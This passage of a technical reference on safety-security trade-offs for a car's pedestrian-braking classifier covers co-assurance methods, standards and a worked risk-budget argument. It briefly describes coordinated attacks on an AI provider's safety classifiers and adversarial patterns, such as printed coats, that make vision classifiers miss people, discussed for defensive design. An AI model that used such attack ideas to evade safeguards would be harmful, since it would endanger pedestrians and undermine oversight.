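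To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. Anthropic says these charges apply in the categories where false positives were rarest as of September 2026, including biology. The charges raise an attacker's cost per attempt, but users whose harmless requests trigger the classifier pay them too.

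These classifiers run alongside the language model and leave its weights unchanged, so answers to requests they don't flag stay the same. Adversarial training changes the model's own weights, so it can change the answer to any input. A car maker could put a similar detector in front of the braking classifier, but a car can't refuse a picture and wait for a better one. The nearest equivalent is to slow down. At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of them would slow the car about once every 200 seconds.

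## How engineers settle conflicts between safety and security requirements

A decision model can show which braking model does less harm at a given attack rate, but the safety and security teams still have to agree on the braking model's requirements. Engineers faced this problem long before they used learned components. Their standard example is a door that must open for people escaping a fire but stay locked to burglars.

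### Four ways requirements interact

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses the door to compare 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. It distinguishes four kinds of interaction, taken from an earlier survey. This report adds the braking examples.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example for the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet | Adversarial training stops some attacks but causes more errors on ordinary pictures |
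| Reinforcement | One measure helps with both | A radar check catches a missed person whether or not an attacker caused the miss |
| Dependence | One requirement can't hold unless the other does | Accuracy tests mean nothing if an attacker can replace the weights |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting the driver's phone contacts on a separate computer |

The same measure can improve safety and weaken security. Remote monitoring helps power plant operators notice faults, but each connection also gives hackers a way in.

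A program can load the wrong weights even without an attacker. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) examined the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found many places where it did not check whether returned data were valid. This could lead it to load incorrect but plausible weights. If that happened in a car, the test results for both clean accuracy and adversarial robustness would describe a different model from the one in use.

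Engineers can often find a conflict like the door's by reading the requirements. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), the security requirement is that an emergency door locks whenever nobody has authenticated. This requirement and the door's safety requirement both mention the output signal that controls the lock, so a search for signals that appear in both sets of requirements will find the pair as a possible conflict. Engineers can settle it by adding a condition, for example that the door unlocks when the fire detector goes off.

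### Why a conflict inside learned weights is harder

The same search would find that both of the brake's requirements concern the classifier's output, but it would not find a contradiction, because a classifier that labelled every picture correctly, altered or not, would satisfy both teams. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart. The conflict appears only when a developer trains and measures real models, so the teams can't settle it from the requirements alone.

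Adding a condition doesn't work for the classifier either. The door's controller uses a fire detector to determine which requirement applies, but the classifier has no reliable signal that somebody has altered a picture, so the same weights have to handle both altered and unaltered pictures.

The brake's conflict is also a matter of degree, whereas a door is either locked or unlocked. Among the methods that Kolb and colleagues compare, Bayesian networks fit this best. These are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Let A be a design choice, U a safety failure and I a security failure. The choice creates a conflict if

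$$\Pr(U\mid A)>\Pr(U\mid \text{not }A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(I\mid \text{not }A)>\Pr(I\mid A)$$

A means locking the door in the first case and, for the brake, installing the robust model. The robust model raises the error rate on ordinary pictures and lowers it on attacked ones, so both conditions hold. The network describes the conflict but doesn't show how many extra errors on ordinary pictures are acceptable. Kolb and colleagues found that none of the 14 methods introduced a new measure for such trade-offs, and concluded that engineers still poorly understand how safety and security interact.

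Lin and colleagues expect that some techniques for improving general robustness will benefit both safety and security, as extra data did on the image benchmarks. A team should therefore look for a better model before concluding that the conflict is unavoidable.

### Separate arguments with agreed exchange points

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, propose that safety and security teams keep their own arguments and methods but exchange information at agreed points. They think attempts to merge the work into one process have failed because the disciplines differ too much. For example, safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may have good reason to hide information, since a published safety argument can show an attacker where a system is weak.

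The mathematics also differs. Safety engineers use fault trees, which show how small failures combine into a large one, and security engineers use attack trees, which do the same for the steps of an attack. Suppose a system can fail in two independent ways, with probabilities of 10% and 20%. A fault tree gives 28%, because either failure may happen by chance. An attack tree gives 20%, on the assumption that the attacker picks the better route. A merged tree has to use one rule or the other, or keep track of which events are deliberate.

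In Johnson and Kelly's framework, both teams record their claims and evidence in a shared format and link related items. If the security team changes an entry about a vulnerability, the linked hazard entries are updated too. For the brake, the teams could link the perturbation budget to the missed-person rate, so that retraining against a larger budget would alert the safety team.

Separate safety and security arguments make good use of specialists and suit organisations whose teams work at different speeds. Johnson and Kelly point out that security patches can arrive faster than engineers can repeat a full analysis of the system. Separate arguments also make it clearer what kind of objection a reviewer is raising. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (in English, "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), discusses Chinese engineering documents, in which one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zhao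 gives the example of an attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the thresholds of a car's perception system. If engineers document this only as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask about the signature.

If neither of the brake's two models meets both teams' limits, the teams will learn this at an exchange point, but somebody still has to settle the conflict by changing a requirement or the design. The teams also have to exchange information often, because every training run can change both results. Johnson and Kelly presented the framework as a candidate solution and described the benefits they expected from it, not the results of a trial.

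### One safety argument that includes attackers

Security-informed safety starts from the principle that a system can't be safe if it isn't secure. Engineers keep one safety argument and treat attacks as additional causes of the hazards in it. Bloomfield and colleagues applied this approach to an experimental autonomous vehicle. They recommend considering security at every stage of development, because developers who add it only after the vehicle works may end up with a design they can't deploy.

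In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada give a procedure for revising an existing safety case. Their earlier assurance case for car software updates treated safety and security as equals, and it helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for secure updates. They later came to doubt the equal treatment because malicious acts can bypass the protections put in place by a safety analysis.

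The researchers demonstrate the new method on a disposable coffee cup. The original safety case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, and it relies on dry storage, printed instructions and weekly checks. The researchers go through the case from the top and mark every assumption, claim and piece of evidence that an attacker could undermine. For example, somebody could poison the cups in the storeroom, so the researchers add restricted access, tamper-proof packaging and vetted staff.

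They rewrite each claim to cover both accidental and malicious causes. They advise against keeping these as separate security claims beside the safety claims, because the two sets overlap and reviewers are less likely to notice how the claims affect each other. The rewritten storage claim is that moisture, pressure and toxic substances can't harm the cups "by accident or malicious action". The weekly check now needs at least two people and a record that nobody can alter.

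The method is good at exposing assumptions that hold for accidents but not for attacks. A safety case for the brake might assume that the classifier rarely misses the same person in several pictures in a row, but a patterned coat could make it miss its wearer every time. The method also limits the security work to attacks that could injure somebody, which helps a manufacturer with few security engineers. It therefore leaves out other attacks, and Bandur and colleagues say it is not a full security analysis.

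The coffee cup is an easy case because its safety and security requirements don't conflict. A locked storeroom costs money but doesn't make the cup more likely to leak. The brake is harder because adversarial training makes it miss more people in ordinary pictures. Even after rewriting a claim to cover both accidents and attacks, engineers still have to decide how many extra misses are acceptable.

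The evidence for the extended claim may be weak too. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that proofs of robustness around individual inputs justify much confidence. Researchers choose the size of the protected region around each input arbitrarily, and nobody can list all the inputs a car will encounter.

### Giving safety priority

Many developers of safety-critical systems put safety first. A fixed priority is quick to apply and doesn't require an estimate of the attack rate. It also has a moral basis, since a death in a fire is usually worse than a burglary. Johnson and Kelly note that safety often takes precedence in practice, but think this has led engineers to oversimplify security.

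If safety comes first, the fire detector unlocks the door. A burglar can then get in by setting off the detector, as Kolb and colleagues mention. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis suggest an answer based on defence in depth, the use of several overlapping protections. Engineers decide the conflict in favour of one side and add a layer of protection for the other. For example, the door could unlock in a fire but have a guard or a camera beside it.

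Menon and Vidalis list other conflicts of this kind. Encryption protects a message but adds complexity and delay to a system that may have to react within a fixed time. After an attack, a security team may want to isolate the affected computer, but other parts of the system may need that computer to reach a safe state. Security engineers want to install patches quickly, while safety engineers have to check each change first. An extra layer of protection, such as a network filter, could block the attack until the safety team has checked the patch.

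For the brake, "safety first" is ambiguous, because a missed pedestrian is a safety failure whether or not an attacker caused the miss. If the rule means the fewest injuries, the manufacturer still needs to know the attack rate to choose a model. If it means the best results on ordinary pictures, the manufacturer would choose the ordinary model, which is easy to attack. That choice is defensible only if the manufacturer also adds protection around the model, such as the radar check, and shows that the protection works under attack.

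### Negotiating the requirements

The teams can also negotiate. In the Architecture Trade-off Analysis Method, one of the techniques that Johnson and Kelly review, software architects work out how a design meets each goal and how the goals affect one another. The analysis typically takes four days and works best at the design stage, so a developer would find it hard to repeat after every training run.

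*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to automate the negotiation. Five agents each propose requirements for one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and legal compliance. When two proposals clash, the agents criticise and revise them for up to three rounds. The system records each step as an argument, along with the other arguments it attacks. A criticism attacks the proposal it objects to, and a revision attacks both the proposal it replaces and the criticism it answers.

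The system uses a theory of argumentation by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung to decide which requirements to keep. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects everything that the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

Their main example is a conflict between safety and speed in an autonomous car:

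1. The safety agent proposes up to 500 milliseconds for a thorough check of the combined sensor data.
2. The efficiency agent objects that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds.
3. The safety agent proposes a fast check within 30 milliseconds for most cases and a slower one for anomalies.
4. The efficiency agent objects that the slow check must not hold up the fast one, which must handle at least 99% of cases.
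5. The safety agent accepts these conditions and includes a fallback.
6. The efficiency agent agrees.

Nothing attacks the last two steps, so the system accepts them. They defeat the objections and the earlier revision, which were the only arguments against the original 500-millisecond proposal. The system therefore accepts that proposal too, although the safety agent has abandoned it. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a record of the original aim, and a later stage merges it into the final requirement. An auditor who read only the list of accepted arguments could mistake the original proposal for a current requirement.

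The agents reached agreement because they found a design that satisfied both sides. If the brake's developer has only the ordinary and the robust model, there may be no such design. The requirements "at least 97% clean accuracy" and "at least 60% robust accuracy" would then conflict. Under the cautious version of the rule, the system accepts neither and leaves the decision to people. Under a second version, it can accept one side according to preset weights. Cheng and colleagues gave safety a weight of 0.3 in the driving case and the other four concerns 0.175 each. When one safety requirement conflicts directly with one security requirement, these weights have the same effect as a fixed priority for safety.

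They tested ArgRE on five systems: the autonomous car, a cash machine, a library, an attendance register and a bookkeeping program. They ran each configuration three times, always with the small language model GPT-4o mini. For three of the systems, three independent raters scored how well the output justified each requirement. Scores for the 21 requirements that appeared both with and without the argumentation step averaged 4.32 out of 5 with it and 3.07 without it.

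That difference is less impressive than it looks, because the raters saw the argument diagrams for the version they found better justified but only a list of final requirements for the other. They also agreed only weakly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, the system could reconstruct the full history of only 41% of accepted requirements, and in the driving case 19%.

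However, the accepted requirements covered fewer of the relevant clauses in standards with the argumentation step (84.7%) than without it (98.2%), as measured by a language model. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the stricter rule for accepting requirements. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

No human teams took part in the negotiations, and nobody tested whether the accepted requirements were right for the products. The study is therefore evidence that such a system can record reasons, but not that it settles conflicts well. A record would still help an assessor of the brake, who needs to know why the manufacturer lowered an accuracy target. But the agents can't work out from a product description how much clean accuracy a robust model loses, so the developer has to measure that first.

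### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. It sets no minimum figures and doesn't rank the three properties. Article 9 comes closer to a rule for conflicts, under which providers must consider how the requirements interact and find an appropriate balance, but it doesn't define that balance.

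These articles don't apply directly to a car's braking system, which falls under separate EU rules on vehicle approval. But the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023), ISO 26262 requires a safety case for road vehicles, and ISO/SAE 21434 requires a security case. A manufacturer could write both about the same classifier without checking that they describe the same weights. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

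In *Devil's in the Detail* (2019), Johnson and Kelly observed that few standards discussed how to manage both safety and security risks, and that even fewer explained how the two interact within a system. ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 are more recent, so this criticism doesn't cover them. PAS 11281, a British code of practice from that time, does address how security affects safety in connected vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a mature vehicle may be able to meet the code's requirements, but that industry will find the security work challenging and needs advice on applying the code in stages.

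British law also treats safety and security differently. Menon and Vidalis explain that companies must keep safety risks as low as reasonably practicable, while operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. They see no fundamental conflict between these duties, but a company that meets one can't assume it has met the other.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues discuss the accuracy trade-off and leave each organisation to decide which property to put first for its own system and use. They give no formula for that decision, so the brake's manufacturer has to set its own limits and justify them.

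### What teams do in practice

Mohamad worked with two large vehicle manufacturers to find out what they needed from security cases, and later studied how safety-critical companies manage security evidence. Individual teams mostly produced the evidence without an organisation-wide framework. The main difficulties were organisational rather than technical.

Studies of other high-risk organisations also suggest that official policy is a poor guide to daily work. Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu (2022), in *Two sides of the same coin*, note that safety and security policies share elements, but that recent studies show people may put them into practice differently. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* adds that managing both involves power relations between professional groups. Johnson and Kelly report that safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams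 are small and may be unable to attend every meeting. A requirement can therefore reflect who attended the meeting as well as the size of the risk.

None of this evidence is specifically about learned components. Bloomfield and colleagues come closest, since their experimental vehicle used machine learning for image recognition and they examined how their industrial partners developed such systems. They identified gaps in the requirements, security and testing, but did not report how the developers chose between accuracy and attack resistance. The methods for joint analysis have also had little practical testing. Kolb and colleagues found mostly small case studies, such as a tyre-pressure monitor and a chemical plant. In an earlier trial on an automotive system, cited by Johnson and Kelly, one such method was most useful at the concept stage and insufficient on its own after that. The concept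 stage is too early to find a conflict between accuracy and attack resistance in a learned component, because there are no trained models to compare.

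## A worked argument for the braking example

Co-assurance methods help two teams exchange information, but they do not specify what a finished argument about a learned component should contain. Four works on learned components go further, but differ in whether they count attacks and ordinary errors towards the same risk target.

### What published cases do with robustness evidence

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine accuracy and robustness in one figure, the probability λ that a model misclassifies the next input it receives in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

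$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. Each cell has to be small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct label. The researchers justify this with the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured.

This figure does not account for attackers. It assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, so a cell counts as almost perfect if the model gets one input in a million wrong, even though an attacker who can find that input succeeds every time.

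Adversarial training lowered λ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures from a simulated underwater robot, but Dong and colleagues warn that it may have made the model less reliable on a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 over all signs. It fell from 0.99 to 0.79 for stop signs and to 0.52 for one-way signs, but hardly changed for crossing signs.

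Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, start from a fixed target. In their example, a car may overlook a stop sign at most 0.2% of the time, and the developer has to show this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149. They then add other causes of failure:

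$$\text{failure probability}\;\le\; t\,(1-o-d)+o$$

Here t is the failure rate in the test, o is the probability that the car is outside its intended area of use, and d is the share of failures that a monitor catches while the car is driving. Inputs from outside the area count as certain failures, because nobody can test them representatively. If o is 0.05%, the highest acceptable t falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. A monitor that catches 30% of failures raises it to 0.21%.

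Wrong labels also use up part of the target. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a failure, the model in the original example must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. All these causes share one target, but the equations have no term for attacks.

Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector treats attacks as a robustness problem alongside sensor noise and bad weather, and lists adversarial training as a measure against missed pedestrians. Errors caused by attacks and other errors therefore count towards the same acceptance criterion. But he gives no attack rate, so a developer can't calculate how much of the criterion attacks use up.

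The fullest public example is a safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) excludes attacks because the safety standard it follows, ISO 21448, excludes them. To limit both missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking, it requires the system to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and raise at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m.

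The pedestrian detector alone produced about two false detections per 1,000 images, twice the limit. SMIRK's design also includes a "safety cage", a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The cage cut false detections to 0.15 per 1,000 images, but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%. The training images included no construction workers, and 92% of the extra misses involved a male construction worker, one of only three human figures in the test images.

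The 3.2% is within the 7% limit, so checking the overall requirement does not reveal the problem. The system may also fail another requirement, which is that in 99% of five-image sequences it misses a pedestrian at most once. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss. The results table lists this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

SMIRK also shows that it matters which error a protective measure prevents. The car brakes only if the radar, the camera and the cage all agree, so a failure in any of them can stop it from braking for a person. An attacker could exploit this with a patterned coat that looks unusual enough for the cage to reject its wearer.

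### The combined argument

None of these works gives attacks a measured share of a risk target that also covers ordinary errors. The argument below does, but it is original to this reference and its numbers are invented.

It counts encounters instead of pictures. An encounter is one person for whom the car should brake. If p is the share of encounters that an attacker has altered, m is the share of people missed in ordinary encounters and a is the share missed in attacked ones, the manufacturer has to show that

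$$(1-p)\,m+p\,a\;\le\;\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The argument divides this risk budget into 0.8 missed people per 1,000 encounters for ordinary errors and 0.2 for attacks.

- Top claim: In its area of use, the braking system misses at most 1 in 1,000 people, counting ordinary errors and attacks together.
  - Assumption: The area of use is streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, without dense fog, and the car rarely leaves it.
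  - Budget claim: The limit of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable, and so is its division into 0.8 and 0.2.
    - Evidence: A hazard analysis, and data on how often comparable braking systems miss people.
  - Ordinary-error claim: Ordinary errors cause at most 0.8 missed people per 1,000 encounters.
    - Evidence: Tests on recorded encounters with different people.
    - Evidence: Separate results for children, wheelchair users, road workers and people at night, with at most 2 missed per 1,000 in each group.
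    - Assumption: The recordings resemble the area of use, and their labels are correct.
  - Attack claim: Attacks cause at most 0.2 missed people per 1,000 encounters.
    - Attacker claim: Attackers can wear or put up printed patterns and can buy the same car to practise on, but they can't change its software.
      - Evidence: An independent team has looked for other practical attacks and found none.
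    - Success claim: Attacks hide a person in at most a share a of attacked encounters.
      - Evidence: Attacks on the complete system, including every sensor, in all permitted weather.
    - Attack-rate claim: Attackers alter at most a share p of encounters.
      - Evidence: A random audit, with planted attacks to measure how many the reviewers recognise.
      - Assumption: The attack rate stays below this ceiling until the next audit.
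  - Same-weights claim: The evidence for ordinary errors and for attacks comes from the weights and settings in the car.
    - Evidence: Both test reports and the car's software contain the same digital fingerprint of the weights.
  - False-alarm claim: Needless hard braking stays below a limit of its own.
    - Evidence: Ordinary driving tests, and attacks designed to make the car brake.

Several parts of this argument come from the published cases. Dong and colleagues suggest deriving a system's target from human performance or from similar existing products, then using fault trees to work out what each component has to achieve. The independent team follows a pattern that Bandur and colleagues recommend whenever a claim depends on having found everything. People who didn't write the list of attacks check it for omissions, though they can't prove that it is complete. The argument reports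 results separately for each group because of SMIRK's construction worker.

### Three candidates

The picture tests don't give the miss rate per encounter. For illustration, suppose the share of people each model misses equals the share of pictures of people it misses, which would be true if it missed the same people every time. The ordinary model then misses 2% of people and the robust model 14%. Suppose also that their error rates under attack, 95% and 35%, apply to attacked encounters.

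The remaining candidate adds a radar rule to the ordinary model, so the car brakes if either the classifier detects a person or the radar detects an obstacle close ahead. The car fails to brake for a person only if both the classifier and the radar miss that person. Suppose the radar fails to detect 3% of the people the classifier misses, with or without an attack on the camera.

| | Ordinary model | Robust model | Ordinary model with radar rule |
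|---|---|---|---|
| Missed per 1,000 ordinary encounters (limit 0.8) | 20 | 140 | 0.6 |
| Missed per 1,000 attacked encounters | 950 | 350 | 28.5 |
| Highest attack rate within the attack budget | 1 in 4,750 | 1 in 1,750 | about 1 in 140 |

The argument for the ordinary model fails at the ordinary-error claim because the miss rate is 25 times the limit. A test on image sequences might repair it, but proof that nobody attacks cars would not. If the car fails to brake only after three misses in a row, and the misses are independent, it would fail to brake for about one person in 125,000. The argument would then depend on the attack claim. If reviewers recognise a fifth of attacks, the manufacturer would have to audit about 71,000 encounters without finding an attack to show that the attack rate is below 1 in 4,750.

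The manufacturer might also rely on the driver. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, but rate needless braking as hardly controllable. An argument that relies on the driver would need evidence of how often drivers notice a pedestrian in time to brake when the system misses one.

The robust model tolerates a higher attack rate, but its ordinary error rate is 175 times the limit. Sequence tests alone can't fix this argument, because even if all the misses were independent, the model would miss 2.7 people per 1,000 three times in a row. The developer would have to reduce the share of missed pictures from 14% to about 9%, for example with more data, and then repeat the attack tests on the new weights. Adding the radar rule to the current robust model would leave 4.2 missed people per 1,000, still above the limit.

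With the radar rule, the ordinary model meets both limits as long as attackers alter no more than about 1 in 140 encounters. An audit of about 2,150 encounters could support that rate, again assuming that reviewers would recognise a fifth of any attacks present and that they find none. But this argument can fail in four other places.

The radar's failure rate has to be measured on people the camera misses, because a child half hidden behind a parked car may be hard for both sensors to detect. The limit of 0.8 allows the radar to fail on 4% of these people. If its true rate is 3%, the team would need about 2,200 of them for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 4%. Finding that many would take about 110,000 encounters, since the camera misses only one person in 50. A radar that failed on only 1% would have a better chance of passing with 200 such people, or about 10,000 encounters,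 so a better radar may cost less than a larger test.

An attacker may also be able to defeat both sensors. The 28.5 in the table applies only if the radar works as well in attacked encounters as in ordinary ones. If an attacker can hide a person from the radar whenever the camera is fooled, the rate returns to 950 and the tolerable attack rate to 1 in 4,750. The security team therefore has to attack the camera and the radar together, because results from attacks on the classifier alone can't support the success claim.

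Errors in the assumptions about the area of use and the labels can also use up the budget. If the car is outside its area of use in one encounter in 2,000, and we count each of these as a certain miss, as Kläs and colleagues recommend, that adds 0.5 misses per 1,000 encounters to the 0.6 and exceeds the budget. A GPS check could keep the car off unsuitable roads, and the effect of the check is easy to measure. If one test encounter in 1,000 has a wrong label, that could hide another missed person per 1,000. To fix this, two people can label every test encounter independently.

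The last weak point is the false-alarm claim, because the radar may report a metal plate or a parked car on a bend as an obstacle.

The manufacturer could add a detector for unusual pictures and slow the car whenever it responds, which avoids the problem with SMIRK's cage. But Kläs and colleagues doubt that a developer can assign a reliable success rate to such detectors, because no dataset represents everything outside the intended use. No dataset represents all future attacks either. The detector may still prevent some injuries, but the manufacturer should not count that benefit in the calculation.

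On these numbers, the ordinary model with the radar rule is the only candidate worth developing further. The result depends on the radar, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are generally better. A manufacturer without a suitable second sensor would have no acceptable candidate.

### The strongest objection to a single budget

Ordinary errors and attacks may be too different to add together. The ordinary miss rate is a fairly stable property of the car and its surroundings, and tests can estimate it. The attack rate depends on what people decide to do, and it can change suddenly. Bandur and colleagues also argue that malicious behaviour differs from an accident. In their coffee-cup example, a lid prevents spills when somebody knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid without anyone noticing. An attacker can likewise look for the one situation in which the radar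 fails.

The budget makes this worse because a system with no defence can pass if attacks are rare. If attackers alter one encounter in 10,000 and succeed every time, they cause 0.1 missed people per 1,000 encounters, which is half of the attack budget. The car would pass even though anyone with the right pattern could go undetected.

This objection is correct. To meet it, the argument must also claim that an attack within the stated limits succeeds in at most 5% of attacked encounters, whatever the attack rate. The ordinary model with the radar rule passes at 2.85%, provided the attacker can't defeat the radar. Without the radar rule, both the ordinary and the robust model fail.

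The single budget is useful despite this limit because it requires the manufacturer to count the ordinary misses that a defence against attacks adds. A security team with a separate target could report adversarial training as a success because it cuts misses in attacked encounters from 950 to 350 per 1,000. The shared budget also includes the increase from 20 to 140 per 1,000 in ordinary encounters. With the radar rule added to either model, the adversarially trained model would cause fewer misses only if attackers altered more than one encounter in six, the break-even rate from the decision models.

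The extra limit doesn't fully answer the objection, because an attack on thousands of cars in one day would hardly change an average over the year. The manufacturer needs a separate plan for that case, such as lowering the cars' top speed remotely until it has a fix.

### Keeping the argument valid

The manufacturer has to repeat the tests for ordinary errors and for attacks after any retraining, even if it was meant to improve performance on only one of them, and after installing a new radar program or changing the confidence threshold. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner can't assume that the tested version is still in use. A car maker that buys its classifier should therefore have the right to block an update until it has repeated both sets of tests.

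The manufacturer should also record each operating point it rejected, with the model's perturbation budget, miss rates by group, results under attack and the reason for the rejection. If the attack rate rises later, engineers can use this record to see which alternative might have become better. An assessor can also use it to check whether the manufacturer set its limits before or after it saw the results. The timing matters for dividing the budget between ordinary errors and attacks. In the example, ordinary errors use only 0.6 of their 0.8, and moving the spare 0.2 to attacks would double the tolerable attack rate. That may be reasonable, but the margin may disappear in the next test.

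Once the cars are on the road, these results should reopen the decision:

| Monitoring result | What it undermines | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds one attack | Attack rate below 1 in 140 | Extend the audit to about 3,400 encounters, and choose again if it finds another |
| Somebody defeats the camera and the radar together | Success rate of at most 5% | Restrict the system at once and repeat the attack tests |
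| A group has more than 2 missed people per 1,000 | Ordinary-error limit | Improve the model or the radar, then repeat both sets of tests |
| Cars leave the area of use more often than expected | Assumption behind the top claim | Restrict the system or test it in the new conditions |
| Needless hard braking exceeds its limit | False-alarm limit | Change the radar rule and measure missed people again |

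When the radar makes the car brake but the classifier has output "no person ahead", the car can save the pictures for a reviewer, so these misses are easy to count. If both sensors miss a person, the manufacturer learns about it only from collisions, complaints and the random audit. The reviewers should therefore look for every missed person in the audited recordings, as well as for signs of an attack.
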